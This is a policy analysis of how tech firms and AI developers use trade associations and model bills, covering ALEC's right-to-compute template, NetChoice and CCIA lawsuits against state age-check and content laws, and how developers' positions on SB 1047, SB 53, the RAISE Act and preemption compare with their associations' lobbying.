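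*'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, an article on the website of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls ALEC's text "essentially identical" to Montana's. Most of the wording matches, but ALEC left out the main duty that Montana's law places on users of AI. A state could still add that duty, because both texts list it as a compelling interest. Text matching could easily miss the omission because the texts are so similar.

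The test in the main clause resembles the strictest one that American courts apply to laws that limit fundamental rights. It could make a city or state agency hesitate to restrict AI. It would do less to stop a future legislature, which can repeal an ordinary law or write an exception into it.

Even supporters have confused versions of the text. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review, but the final law contains neither. The bill's title suggests that legislators replaced a shutdown requirement with the risk policy before passing the bill.

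Other groups then promoted the idea. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) recommended it to states and linked to both Montana's law and ALEC's model. Legislators in several states had bills under consideration in 2026:

- **New Hampshire.** The House passed HB 1124 by voice vote on March 11, after a committee had approved it 15–0. The Senate sent it for further study on May 14, according to the New Hampshire General Court's record of the bill. Business NH Magazine's *'Right to compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* reported that it mirrors ALEC's language. The bill also bases the right on the state's constitutional protection of privacy, which neither Montana's law nor ALEC's model mentions.
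- **Ohio.** A House committee approved an amended HB 392 on June 10, as FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* records. Legislators had introduced it in July 2025, about five weeks before ALEC adopted its model. Like Montana's law, it would require risk policies for critical infrastructure.
- **South Carolina.** Legislators introduced H. 4657 in January, also with a requirement for risk policies. It was in committee in March.

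A similar measure in Idaho failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. None of these bills had become law as of the latest record for each.

Supporters' accounts credit think tanks with promoting these bills and do not mention any AI developer. Developers would benefit from fewer restrictions, but that is not evidence that they asked for the bills. ALEC does not publish a list of its corporate members, and Google and Facebook announced in 2014 that they would stop working with it, as Hertel-Fernandez noted in *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity* (2014).

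### Why a company would use a network

Joining a network is cheap for a company that operates nationwide. ALEC's top dues of $25,000 come to $500 per state, while car dealers' extra lobbying after a merger cost at least $135,000 a year in a single state. But the dues cover only the text of a bill and introductions to legislators, so a company may still need a lobbyist in each state where the bill has a chance of passing.

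The company also gets more distance from the law than it would by lobbying for it directly. By the time a bill reaches a state legislature, ALEC's task force and board have approved it and a local politician has sponsored it. The company can truthfully say that elected officials chose the policy, even if its own lawyer wrote the first draft.

Finally, a company would rather follow one rule than 50 different state rules. Model bills can help only if legislators copy them faithfully, and the right-to-compute texts already differ on critical infrastructure. Federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws, would produce uniform rules more reliably, but it requires Congress to agree.

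### Expertise and the problem of one-sided advice

Legislators who use model bills say they need the help. Gene Whisnant, a part-time state representative in Oregon, called ALEC "a great resource" in 2012. His staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was not in session. AI has probably made legislators need more help. Morabito counted about 130 state AI bills in 2023 and well over 1,000 in 2025, and few part-time legislators can become experts in the subject between sessions.

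Templates can also make laws more consistent. The Uniform Commercial Code, which gives companies in different states nearly the same rules for sales and loans, began as a template from legal experts. A legislature that borrows a tested text may avoid drafting mistakes, but copying can also spread them, as when ALEC copied Montana's faulty grammar.

Free expertise often comes from only one side, which weakens this defence. Patrick Hope, a progressive legislator in Virginia, said that even some of his allies had introduced ALEC bills without hearing how they might affect workers.

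A model bill may also address a problem that a state does not have. In March 2026, Wyoming Governor Mark Gordon vetoed a bill on enforcing federal gun laws and another on union dues. Wyoming Public Media's *New laws* (2026) reported that he complained in his veto letters about "think-tanks-for-hire" that wanted a win in Wyoming for their national scorecards. All 23 of the state's county sheriffs had testified against the gun bill.

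Groups outside business also write templates. ALICE, which a University of Wisconsin professor founded in 2012, offers state lawmakers a library of bills, but it has no legislators as members and far less money than ALEC. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds* provides separate clauses, rather than a complete bill, that lawmakers can adapt to regulate the systems that choose what people see on social media. The institute publishes these clauses under its own name. ALEC now puts its name on its model bills too, but a legislator who reads one on its website may still not learn which company or association proposed it.

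## Lawsuits by industry associations against state technology laws

A company that fails to stop a bill in a state legislature can still sue to block the law, either in its own name or through an association. NetChoice and CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, have repeatedly sued states over technology laws. Most of their recent cases concern limits on children's use of social media.

### Why a company lets an association sue

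A company that sues over a child-safety law may look as if it is fighting parents. If an association sues instead, the case carries the association's name. A parent who hears about *NetChoice v. Fitch*, NetChoice's challenge to Mississippi's age checks for social media, may not think of any particular company. Any blame spreads across the association's members, as it does with lobbying.

This protection is limited because judges often discuss members by name, and some causes are so unpopular that even an association may not want to take them up. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. Most of the internet industry stayed out of the case because it didn't want to defend such sites publicly, according to Masnick and Gellis in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt. Techdirt argues that the industry's absence hurt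 it in later cases about social media.

Companies also benefit from sharing the cost of lawsuits, because many states have passed similar laws. An association's lawyers can reuse their research and arguments from one state to the next. Scott Keller, for example, has represented NetChoice against both Tennessee and Mississippi.

Companies outside a trade association can free ride on its lawsuit if the court blocks a law for everyone, but a court may block the law only for the association's members. A trial judge in Mississippi stopped the state from enforcing its law against nine platforms owned by NetChoice members, although an appeals court later lifted the order. An order limited to members gives other companies a selective incentive to join.

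### The test for suing on members' behalf

To challenge a law in federal court, a plaintiff normally has to show that the law injures it, a requirement called standing. NetChoice runs no social network, so an age-check law does not apply to it. It relies instead on associational standing, the right of an association to sue on behalf of its members.

The test for when an association can sue on its members' behalf comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). North Carolina had banned state quality grades on closed containers of apples. Washington's growers shipped about 40 million containers a year with the state's grades printed on them, and nearly 500,000 went to North Carolina. Some growers had to remove the grades or stop using printed containers. A state commission, elected and funded by growers and dealers, sued on their behalf. The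 Court treated the commission like a trade association and struck down North Carolina's ban.

An association has to meet three conditions, which NetChoice could meet as follows in a suit against an age-check law.

| Condition in *Hunt* | How NetChoice could meet it |
|---|---|
| Its members would have standing to sue on their own | At least one member runs a platform that would have to check ages |
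| The interests it seeks to protect are relevant to its purpose | NetChoice exists partly to oppose limits on online business and speech |
| Neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part | It asks the court to stop enforcement, not to pay each member for its losses |

An association can sue even if the law injures only one of its members. Associations usually ask for an injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing the law. This helps every affected member, and the court doesn't have to calculate what each one lost. A preliminary injunction applies while the case continues. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026), a case about Tennessee's law, the Sixth Circuit appeals court accepted two kinds of harm to members as a possible basis for one: the loss of free speech and compliance costs they could not recover from the state.

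An association cannot gain standing to sue by spending its own money on a campaign against a law. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument from medical associations that opposed looser rules on an abortion drug. Bloomberg Law's *Abortion Pill Ruling on Standing Raises Hurdles for Trade Groups* (2024) reported that lawyers increasingly expected lower courts to look more closely at business associations' claims of harm.

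### Justice Thomas's objection

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the abortion-drug ruling but wrote separately to question associational standing. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes between parties, and Thomas argued that a plaintiff traditionally had to show a violation of its own rights. Under *Hunt*, an association can sue because a law injures one member, even if millions of its other members are uninjured.

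He also saw a problem with the remedy. Because the association itself has no injury, an order is useful only if it protects the members, who are not parties to the case. The members may also want a different outcome from the association, such as a settlement when the association wants to continue.

Thomas added that if an association loses, its members might be able to sue again over the same issue. A company that leaves a case to its association may therefore risk less than one that sues under its own name.

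The Supreme Court defended associational standing on practical grounds in a 1986 case, noting that associations already have expertise and money and that people often join them to protect shared interests. In a later case, Justice Thomas replied that practical advantages cannot override the Constitution. No other justice joined his opinion, and no party had asked the Court to abandon the doctrine, so *Hunt* remains the law.

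### Facial and as-applied challenges

An association also has to choose between a facial challenge, in which it asks a court to strike down a law as a whole, and an as-applied challenge, in which it argues only that the law is unconstitutional when the state uses it against a particular company, product or activity.

Suppose a law requires age checks on ten online services. Three show users a feed of posts that the company selects, and the other seven handle payments or deliveries. A company that runs one of the feeds could bring an as-applied challenge and present evidence about that feed alone. If it won, the state could still enforce the law against the other nine services.

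A facial challenge could free all ten services from the law, but the court would have to consider each of them. In most constitutional cases, the challenger has to show that no situation exists in which the law would be valid, or that the law lacks a plainly legitimate scope. The test is easier in free-speech cases, where a court can strike down the whole law if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Supreme Court has not set a ratio, so showing that the law is unconstitutional for three of the ten services might or might not be enough.

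### What *Moody v. NetChoice* changed

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove, rank or label users' posts. NetChoice and CCIA brought facial challenges to both, and trial judges blocked the laws. One appeals court largely agreed with the associations about Florida's law, while another ruled for Texas.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside both appeals rulings because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. The lawyers and judges had focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the laws might also apply to direct messages, online marketplaces and other services. The Court told the lower courts to determine each law's full scope, decide which applications were constitutional and weigh them against those that were not.

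The ruling also helped the associations. A majority of the justices said that selecting and arranging other people's posts is protected speech, and that Texas probably could not force Facebook or YouTube to change the mix of views in their main feeds. Hudson (2024), in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, noted that Justice Samuel Alito dismissed much of this as "nonbinding dicta", remarks that lower courts need not follow. Lyons (2024), in *NetChoice and the Art of the Facial Challenge*, attributed the associations' defeat to the type of claim they chose, since most of the justices had endorsed their main argument.

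Justice Amy Coney Barrett advised NetChoice's members to challenge the laws as applied to the services that concerned them most. Justice Clarence Thomas went further and argued that federal courts have no power to strike down laws on their face. If the Court adopted that position and his view that associations cannot sue on their members' behalf, an association could challenge a law only as applied to the association itself.

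### Why an association struggles to supply the facts

Whether a feed counts as speech can depend on how it works. Barrett thought the answer might differ between an algorithm that carries out a company's content rules and one that shows users more of what they already like. Meta's engineers can explain in court how Facebook's feed ranks posts, but NetChoice has to get this information from its members, some of which compete with each other and may not want to reveal it. A member that provides documents and witnesses also becomes more visible in the case, which it may have hoped to avoid.

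Under *Hunt*, an association can sue only if the case does not require individual members to take part, but since *Moody*, courts want detailed evidence about individual members' products. A few witnesses from member companies may satisfy both requirements. Still, the more a claim depends on differences between members' products, the weaker the case for letting an association bring it.

In the Mississippi case, NetChoice added as-applied claims about its members' platforms after the appeals court lifted a first injunction, according to Biometric Update's *NetChoice back in appeals court over injunction on Mississippi age assurance law*. The trial judge then blocked the law again. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce it while the case continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that NetChoice would probably win.

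On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, lifted the second injunction too. It called the injunction "premature, if not unwarranted" (Konnath, 2026, *5th Circ. Again Unblocks Miss. Child Online Safety Law*). NetChoice had failed to prove that the law was unconstitutional as applied to its members' individual sites. A NetChoice lawyer told Biometric Update that the ruling was about "procedure and paperwork" (*Mississippi age checks survive court challenge as Indiana hits VPN limits*). The court did not declare the law constitutional, but Mississippi can enforce it in the meantime.

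In Florida, the case returned to the judge who had first blocked the state's content-moderation law five years earlier. The associations presented evidence about six platforms. In June 2026 the judge found that the companies' content rules influenced all six feeds, so the First Amendment applied to them. He also found it impossible for platforms to obey a provision that prohibits placing posts by or about political candidates either above or below other posts. But he refused to decide the case without a trial, as Masnick and Gellis report in *facial challenge*. They blame *Moody* for the delay.

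### The record to December 2026

NetChoice's press releases are a poor guide to its record in court. One listed Ohio among its victories, but an appeals court later ruled for the state. The table is instead based on court documents and news reports, and it covers challenges to 14 state laws. NetChoice has also sued over other laws, so 14 is a minimum.

| Latest reported result | States | Laws |
|---|---|---|
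| A trial court has blocked the law, at least in part | Arkansas (2), Louisiana, Nebraska | 4 |
| An appeals court has ruled for the state | Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio | 3 |
| The dispute continues after earlier rulings | Florida, Tennessee, Texas (2) | 4 |
| A new suit has no reported ruling | Indiana, New York (2) | 3 |

CCIA joined NetChoice in the Florida case and both Texas cases, all of which remain unresolved.

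NetChoice has done best in trial courts. It won permanent injunctions against an Arkansas law in April 2025 and later against Louisiana's age limits, according to Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins permanent injunction to Louisiana social media age check law*. In June 2026 it persuaded a judge to block Nebraska's parental-consent requirement (Capriel, 2026, *Nebraska Social Media Age Verification Law Partially Blocked*). The Louisiana injunction may not last, because the case was before the Fifth Circuit by June, according to Gellis, Masnick and colleagues in *5th circuit*.

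The appeals courts have been less receptive. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in June 2026. In October the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia and Florida, lifted an injunction against Georgia's age checks because NetChoice had not shown that it was likely to win (Aaro, 2026, *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*). NetChoice then asked the court to delay the ruling's effect because it planned to go to the Supreme Court (Caulder, 2026, *NetChoice Presses To Delay Georgia Parental Consent Law*).

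The contrast arises partly because states appeal when they lose, so many of the appeals concern injunctions that NetChoice had already won and could only keep or lose. Even an injunction that an appeals court later lifts can benefit NetChoice's members, since they do not have to comply with the law in the meantime.

Associations can also argue that a federal law overrides the state's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *§ 230 Preempts Texas Mandates on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that Section 230 overrode a Texas requirement to keep certain harmful content away from known minors. The panel distinguished liability for what users post, which Section 230 limits, from liability for failing to follow a rule such as an age check. This argument may suit an association better than one about free speech, because it depends more on what the state law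 requires and less on how each feed works. In October, the Fifth Circuit set aside the panel's ruling in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) so that all the court's judges could rehear the case.

### The free-speech argument and the states' reply

NetChoice argues that age checks restrict lawful speech for adults as well as children. A site cannot tell who is under 16 without checking everyone, so adults have to give up personal information before they can read or post. Some people will stay away to protect their privacy. NetChoice also says that parents, not governments, should decide how children use the internet.

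The states reply that they are regulating business practices. In December 2025, 33 states and the District of Columbia supported Arkansas in a brief to a federal appeals court. According to Biometric Update's *NetChoice keeps fighting Arkansas’ efforts to regulate youth access to social media*, they accused NetChoice of claiming that the Constitution gives companies like Google and Meta "a veto for any law that regulates their practices". They argued that free speech does not include a right to make contracts with children or use addictive features to exploit them.

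Which argument is stronger depends partly on the particular law. A ban on overnight notifications is more like ordinary product regulation than an age check that adults must pass to reach a political discussion. But a state can't avoid the free-speech problem just by calling a law product regulation. A judge who blocked Arkansas's replacement law in 2026 found that NetChoice was likely to win most of its free-speech claims even under a fairly lenient test, and that the law's ban on "addictive practices" was probably too vague.

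NetChoice's members do not always agree with its lawsuits. Meta has lobbied for laws that make app stores check ages, which would ease pressure on its own platforms, while NetChoice has gone to court against such laws. The laws can burden Google, another member, because it runs an app store. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce its app-store law during an appeal, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*.

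### Whether lawsuits change bills before they pass

A legislator who expects a lawsuit might weaken, redraft or drop a bill. This effect is hard to measure because a bill that never gets a hearing leaves little evidence of why it stalled. A better test would compare similar bills in neighbouring states before and after an appeals court ruling that binds only some of those states.

Arkansas amended its law after losing to NetChoice in court in April 2025. The new version covered addictive features and notifications, and it applied to residents who used virtual private networks to hide their location. Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas, but faces forever war against age assurance* reported that NetChoice sued again and won a preliminary injunction. The first suit therefore seems to have influenced what Arkansas wrote, but it did not stop the state from legislating again.

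Other states have also kept passing technology laws despite the lawsuits, though the suits may still discourage legislators elsewhere. Alabama's app-store bill passed 35–0 in 2026, although NetChoice had already sued over similar laws. In November, NetChoice challenged two New York social media laws, one on mental-health warnings and one on content for minors (Berg, 2026, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*; Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law*). A court had already blocked a similar warning law in Colorado.

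### AI laws and xAI's decision to sue alone

None of the 14 laws counted targets chatbots or frontier AI models. An association that challenged such a law on free-speech grounds would probably need even more technical evidence than NetChoice does now. In *Moody*, Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it has a large language model remove "hateful" posts without defining the term. A court could ask a similar question about a chatbot's answers, and the result might depend on how each developer trained its model.

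xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California in its own name over a law that requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. Its argument that the law would expose trade secrets helps explain why it did not leave the case to an association. Whether a dataset is a trade secret depends on what a particular company collected and how well it kept it secret. An association would need that information from each developer, and developers are unlikely to want to share it with competitors.

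xAI sued alone, so it could choose its own arguments and decide whether to settle. It also had to pay the full cost of the lawsuit and accept public attention as a company that opposed transparency.

A company that goes to court under its own name can still get help from associations, as Anthropic did in its case against the Pentagon. Lee reported that in April 2026 CCIA also supported Apple, Google and Meta in a dispute over whether Section 230 protected them from liability for apps and payment tools on their platforms. In such cases, the company provides the facts about its products, and the association explains why the outcome matters to the rest of the industry.

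## What AI developers say and what their associations lobby for

Legislative records often show more clearly than lawsuits whether companies agree with their associations. In California, committee staff publish an analysis of each bill that lists the organisations registered for and against it. If a company and its association are on opposite sides, they disagree publicly about the same text.

A divergence here means that a company took a position on a specific measure and an association it belonged to took the opposite one. General calls for AI regulation do not count.

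### Positions on four measures

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had reason to care about four measures in 2024 and 2025:

- **SB 1047** (California, 2024) would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down.
- **SB 53** (California, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.
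- **The RAISE Act** (New York, 2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents.
- **Federal preemption** would stop states from enforcing some or all of their own AI laws.

The first table lists the positions companies took in their own names. A dash means that no position appears in California's bill analyses or in the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

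| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Supported | – | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | – | – | Supported |
| Meta | "Concerns" | – | – | Supported |
| Microsoft | No position | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Opposed | – | – | Supported |

The second table covers the associations on the three state bills. A dash again means no recorded position.

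| Association | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Frontier developers known to be members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | – | OpenAI and Anthropic, by October 2024; Google, 2025 |
| CCIA | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Opposed | Google and Meta, 2024 |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | – | Google, August 2025 |
| BSA | Opposed unless amended | Opposed | – | OpenAI, July 2024 |
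| NetChoice | – | – | Opposed | Google and Meta, 2024 |
| Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | Opposed | – | Unconfirmed |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | – | Unconfirmed |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | – | – | Publishes no full list |

BSA's entry for SB 53 is an inference, because the official list has a "Business Software Association", which is presumably BSA, slightly misnamed.

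### SB 1047 before and after its amendments

Trade associations registered opposition to SB 1047 before the developers did. An early analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 19 organisations as opposed and two more as opposed unless amended, but no frontier developer on either side. The opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members can have had little direct stake in frontier models, so the length of such a list is a poor measure of how many affected companies object.

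The developers' own positions became public over the summer. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a later committee analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". Still, Meta told lawmakers in a letter quoted by Local News Matters that the bill would deter AI innovation in California. Google wrote that the bill would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

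Microsoft's position is less clear. It said it had taken no position and would prefer federal legislation, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. But The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) mentions a long letter about the bill that Microsoft sent to lawmakers. A company can ask for many changes without registering for or against a bill, so Microsoft could take no position and still take part in the debate.

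In July 2024 Anthropic said it could not support the bill without changes. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, rather than punish them before any harm occurred. In August Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the penalty for perjury, changed the legal standard for developers and dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

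On August 21, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a letter about the amended bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Amodei stopped short of endorsing the bill and later said that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about it. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier models.

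The associations still opposed the bill after it was amended. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto the day after Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about the bill. The Chamber of Progress also urged a veto. Its technology policy director complained of "science fiction fantasies" in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Newsom vetoed the bill.

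OpenAI and Google therefore agreed with their associations, and Meta took the same side but described its position in softer terms. Anthropic may have diverged from TechNet, but it may not yet have been a member when the legislature voted in August. TechNet's *Member Announcements* lists Anthropic's arrival just before that of a group of companies including Cohere. Axios dated that group's arrival to October 1, 2024, so Anthropic had joined by then.

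### Supporting regulation without supporting the bill

Almost everyone in the dispute claimed to favour safety or regulation of some kind. Meta's state policy manager said the company was "aligned" with Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on innovation, especially open-source AI. The US Chamber of Commerce said government regulation had an "important and appropriate role" but asked for a veto of the bill.

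In its letter, OpenAI wrote that it supported federal regulation and named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. It said that one would back the federal AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would strengthen AI education. OpenAI's descriptions of the bills don't mention any new duty for developers. The company may have sincerely favoured federal rules without having a binding federal bill to offer as an alternative to SB 1047.

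The California Chamber's coalition also used voluntary promises to argue against the bill. It noted that many of its members had signed safety commitments at the White House, and presented this as part of a national approach that states should not fragment. The coalition did not say which members had signed, but OpenAI was among the companies that had made the commitments. Wiener cited similar promises in the bill's defense, telling KQED that it simply required companies to do the safety testing they had already promised to do.

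The associations reasonably objected that promising to test a model is different from accepting legal liability if someone else misuses it. The coalition compared such liability to holding an engine maker responsible for any dangerous car that another company builds around its engine. A developer could share this concern and still keep all its safety promises.

### SB 53 and the clearest divergence

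After the veto, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based on the recommendations of an expert group Newsom had convened. It relied mainly on disclosure and did not require specific tests or ban developers from releasing risky models.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated September 11, is the best record of positions on the bill. It lists Anthropic as the only frontier developer in support and no frontier developer in opposition. Its summary names the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, and its full list adds the Consumer Technology Association, the "Business Software Association" and a Los Angeles business federation. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce were opposed unless amended.

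Legislators had weakened the bill considerably over the summer.

| Provision | Earlier version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Removed |
| Annual revenue that makes a frontier developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees only |
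| Assessments of risks from internal use of models | Public | Summaries go confidentially to the state |

The associations' recorded positions did not change. The committee's July analysis already listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed, and the California Chamber's coalition as opposed unless amended. In September, committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments were only days old. But lack of time cannot explain the position of TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber, because their joint letter discusses the September 5 amendments.

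Anthropic announced its endorsement on September 8, three days after those amendments. It disagreed with TechNet partly about whom the law should cover. Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies, while the three associations objected that a small developer could also build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom's expert group had raised the same problem, so the objection was not just a pretext.

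One of the coalition's arguments against SB 1047 was that the bill would affect start-ups and small businesses. A year later, the associations wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, which could have brought small developers under more of its rules. These arguments seem somewhat at odds, but they can both be right, since the first concerned businesses that build on large models and the second concerned developers of powerful ones. Still, an association that objects both when a bill affects small companies and when it exempts them can support few bills.

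The associations also asked for a 60-day period to correct violations, more time to investigate incidents and stronger protection for trade secrets. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted future rules to require more detail about developers' safety tests. It said SB 53 made official what it and many other frontier developers already did, so complying would probably require little extra work from Anthropic.

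In September 2025, Anthropic was asking legislators to pass the bill, while TechNet was asking them to reject it unless they changed it. Anthropic had joined TechNet at least 11 months earlier and may still have been a member.

OpenAI's position is less clear. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company took no public stance on SB 53 but wrote to Newsom asking California to align its rules with federal and global ones. A legislator could reasonably read that as opposition to a new state law. But KQED links to a Politico report that OpenAI apparently had some input into the September amendments, so it may have preferred changing the bill to fighting it.

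### Why an association's position is not always its members'

Associations account for most of the public record on the RAISE Act. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against it in the legislature without success. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that by November 2025 tech groups were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it.

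The bill they opposed was stricter than California's SB 53 in some respects. The version that passed the legislature required developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the law after changes, so those who opposed the bill in 2025 did not necessarily oppose the final text.

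The Future of Life Institute says that Meta opposed the RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups", and names CCIA, the AI Alliance and the New York association Tech:NYC. The institute's only stated evidence is Meta's affiliation with these groups, though Meta may well have agreed with them.

The same reasoning gives a false answer on SB 53. The institute lists TechNet's opposition under Google because TechNet represents Google. TechNet also recruited Anthropic, which supported the bill. If membership established a company's position, Anthropic would have both supported and opposed SB 53. The method also hides disagreement, because it assumes that a silent company agrees with its association.

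The institute is on the official list of SB 53's supporters, which is another reason to check its summaries against the original documents. For example, it mentions third-party evaluations and incident reporting in its account of OpenAI's case against SB 1047, but OpenAI raised neither in its August 2024 letter. OpenAI argued mainly that regulation should be federal and that the bill would harm the state's technology industry.

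### Preemption and OpenAI's call for national rules

Developers took clearer positions on preemption. In August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). TechNet and CCIA also supported preemption, so all three companies agreed with at least one of their associations. Anthropic opposed preemption that year, again disagreeing with TechNet.

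The Future of Life Institute suggests that Anthropic later moved away from this position, because Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 said the federal government was the best place to regulate frontier AI. But the two views are compatible, since Anthropic added that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress reached agreement, which is a reason to let states act until there is a federal law. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore both call for federal regulation and still disagree about what should happen in the meantime.

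On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This went further than its 2024 letter, which pointed to voluntary commitments and to bills that mostly supported research and government institutions. OpenAI had already become more positive about state laws. In April 2026, a spokesperson cited its work with lawmakers in California and New York and said the company hoped those states' laws would inform a national framework.

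OpenAI's call for national rules does not by itself put it at odds with its associations. The California Chamber's coalition also asked for a national approach in 2024 while trying to defeat a state bill. Companies that want national rules may still disagree about whether a federal law should impose new duties on developers or mainly remove those that states have imposed. Any such disagreement would become clear if Congress considered a bill with binding safety requirements, and OpenAI and TechNet, BSA or ITI had to say whether they supported it.

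### When developers oppose each other

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported different bills in 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would protect frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they published a safety plan and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protection would cover deaths or serious injuries to at least 100 people and property damage of more than $1 billion.

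Anthropic opposed this bill and supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents that could lead to a catastrophe. It would also make them liable if their models caused a child serious harm, including severe emotional distress.

OpenAI argued that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Two legal scholars told Munis that the bill required too little of developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University said intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

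OpenAI and Anthropic had both joined TechNet and ITI. An association that needed nearly all its members to agree before taking a position would have to stay silent on SB 3444 and leave each company to lobby for itself, as both did.

### How often companies and associations diverged

Five companies and four measures give 20 possible comparisons, but most are impossible because the company took no recorded position of its own.

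| Result | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Company and association broadly agreed | 6 | OpenAI, Google and Meta on SB 1047 and on preemption |
| They clearly diverged | 2 | Anthropic on SB 53 and on preemption |
| They partly diverged | 1 | Anthropic on SB 1047 |
| No comparison possible | 11 | Microsoft on all four; the other four companies on the RAISE Act; OpenAI, Google and Meta on SB 53 |

All the divergences involve Anthropic, as does the later dispute with ITI over chip exports. The record does not show that AI developers commonly endorse a safety bill in public while their associations lobby against it. More often, a company says it supports regulation in general and either opposes the bill too or takes no position on it.

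Both clear divergences count only if Anthropic stayed in TechNet through 2025, which is uncertain because associations do not reliably announce departures. The labels are also crude, since "opposed unless amended" could describe a group that wants two small changes or one whose demands would remove most of the bill.

The 11 missing comparisons could change the findings considerably. On SB 53, Google may have been content to let its associations object, had no strong view, or privately preferred the bill to pass. The official list would look the same in all three cases. Companies can also lobby without publishing a position. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in spring 2024, months before its letter against SB 1047, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

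Association letters also don't show how members argued or voted. TechNet opposed SB 1047 outright but took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53, and it joined the other associations in thanking Wiener for his changes. Anthropic might have pushed for this softer position from within, but the simpler explanation is that SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 had. CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce softened their positions in the same way, and neither is known to have had Anthropic as a member.

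## Leaving an association as a political signal

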